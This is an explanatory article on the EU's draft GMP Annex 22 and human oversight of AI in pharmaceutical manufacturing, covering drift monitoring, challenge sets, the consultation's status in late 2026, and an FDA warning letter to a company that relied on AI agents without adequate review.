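The consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of deviations, which are departures from its normal procedures. The quality team approved every rating, and each looked plausible. When staff later compared sites, they found that the tool had rated every deviation at one site as medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. It gave a low or medium rating when words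 such as "sterile" were absent. This is one consultant's anecdote, without figures, but it shows how reviewing outputs one at a time can miss a pattern at one site. The draft includes geographical sites among its examples of subgroups.

Human errors are usually spread more widely than a model's. Suppose ten inspectors each miss 8% of glass particles, and one of them begins to miss 40%. The overall miss rate rises from 8% to 11.2%. If the same model runs on all ten lines and a change in the glass causes it to miss 40%, the overall rate rises to 40%. A second check also helps less with a model, because running the same image through the same fixed model again catches nothing new. Two inspectors who each miss 8% independently would both miss a particle only 0.64% of the time, though in practice some particles are hard for everyone.

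The qualification test may be a good way to approve an AI system, but the usual yearly retest is too infrequent for one. A company that requalifies its inspectors once a year assumes that their skills change slowly, but a model's performance can drop in an afternoon, after someone replaces a lamp or updates the software. A short check every shift, like the chemist's injections of the standard, would suit an AI system better. Klimas does recommend monitoring for drift, preferably continuously.

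A challenge set is also much easier to build for inspecting vials, which either contain a particle or don't, than for a language model that writes investigation reports on failed batches. The company can't list every way such a report might be wrong, and experts may disagree about whether a given report is wrong. Klimas accepts that irreversible decisions to release a batch, and fully autonomous controls with no independent second check, might have to remain off limits.

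*Artificial Intelligence and the Validated State* (Mullan, Dayton and Stauffer, 2026), published in ISPE's magazine, takes nearly the opposite view. It would let AI help develop a test method, for example by searching for the best conditions for detecting leaks in packaging. The company would then lock every parameter before validation, and only a deterministic, explainable procedure would run in production. This would keep neural networks out of the measurement altogether, which seems stricter than the draft. Locking usefully prevents changes to the model, but a locked method can still go wrong when its inputs change, as the mammography software in Aberdeen did.

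### Where the draft stands in December 2026

The consultation closed in October 2025. EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and a request from industry associations to permit generative AI in critical uses under a robust risk-based framework. In an interview for *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP* (O'Connell, 2026), Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said the drafting group would next have to decide whether to stop classifying models as deterministic or probabilistic and look instead at their impact on product quality and patients, and at how companies can reduce the risks.

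EMA held the workshop on this question on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics for the public first day, and an industry association was to lead each one. EMA also invited academics and other regulators, and its drafting group was to review the contributions in private on the second day. Even so, companies that want to use these models had an unusually large part in presenting the evidence.

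As of early December, EMA does not appear to have published the final annex or the report it expected from the workshop. In February it had hoped to publish the annex by the end of 2026, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the date. The exclusion therefore remains a proposal, and the final annex may well relax it.

### An American warning letter

In the United States, FDA has already acted against a company for its use of AI, under rules that predate the technology. FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, objects that a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs had AI agents write its product specifications, procedures and master production records, and did not adequately review the results. The company had also distributed drugs without first validating its manufacturing process. When the inspectors pointed this out, the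 company replied that it had not known about the requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

Besides the problems with the company's use of AI, the inspectors found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. It has since stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised person from its quality unit has to review and clear every output or recommendation. *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that earlier AI-related warning letters were about whether an AI system was itself a medical device.

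Human review of this kind resembles what the European draft calls for when generative AI is used in less critical work. A reviewer who knew the rules would have caught errors in the documents the agent wrote. The missing process validation would have been harder to catch, because there was no document to review. The quality unit would have needed a list of legal requirements from a source other than the agent to notice it.
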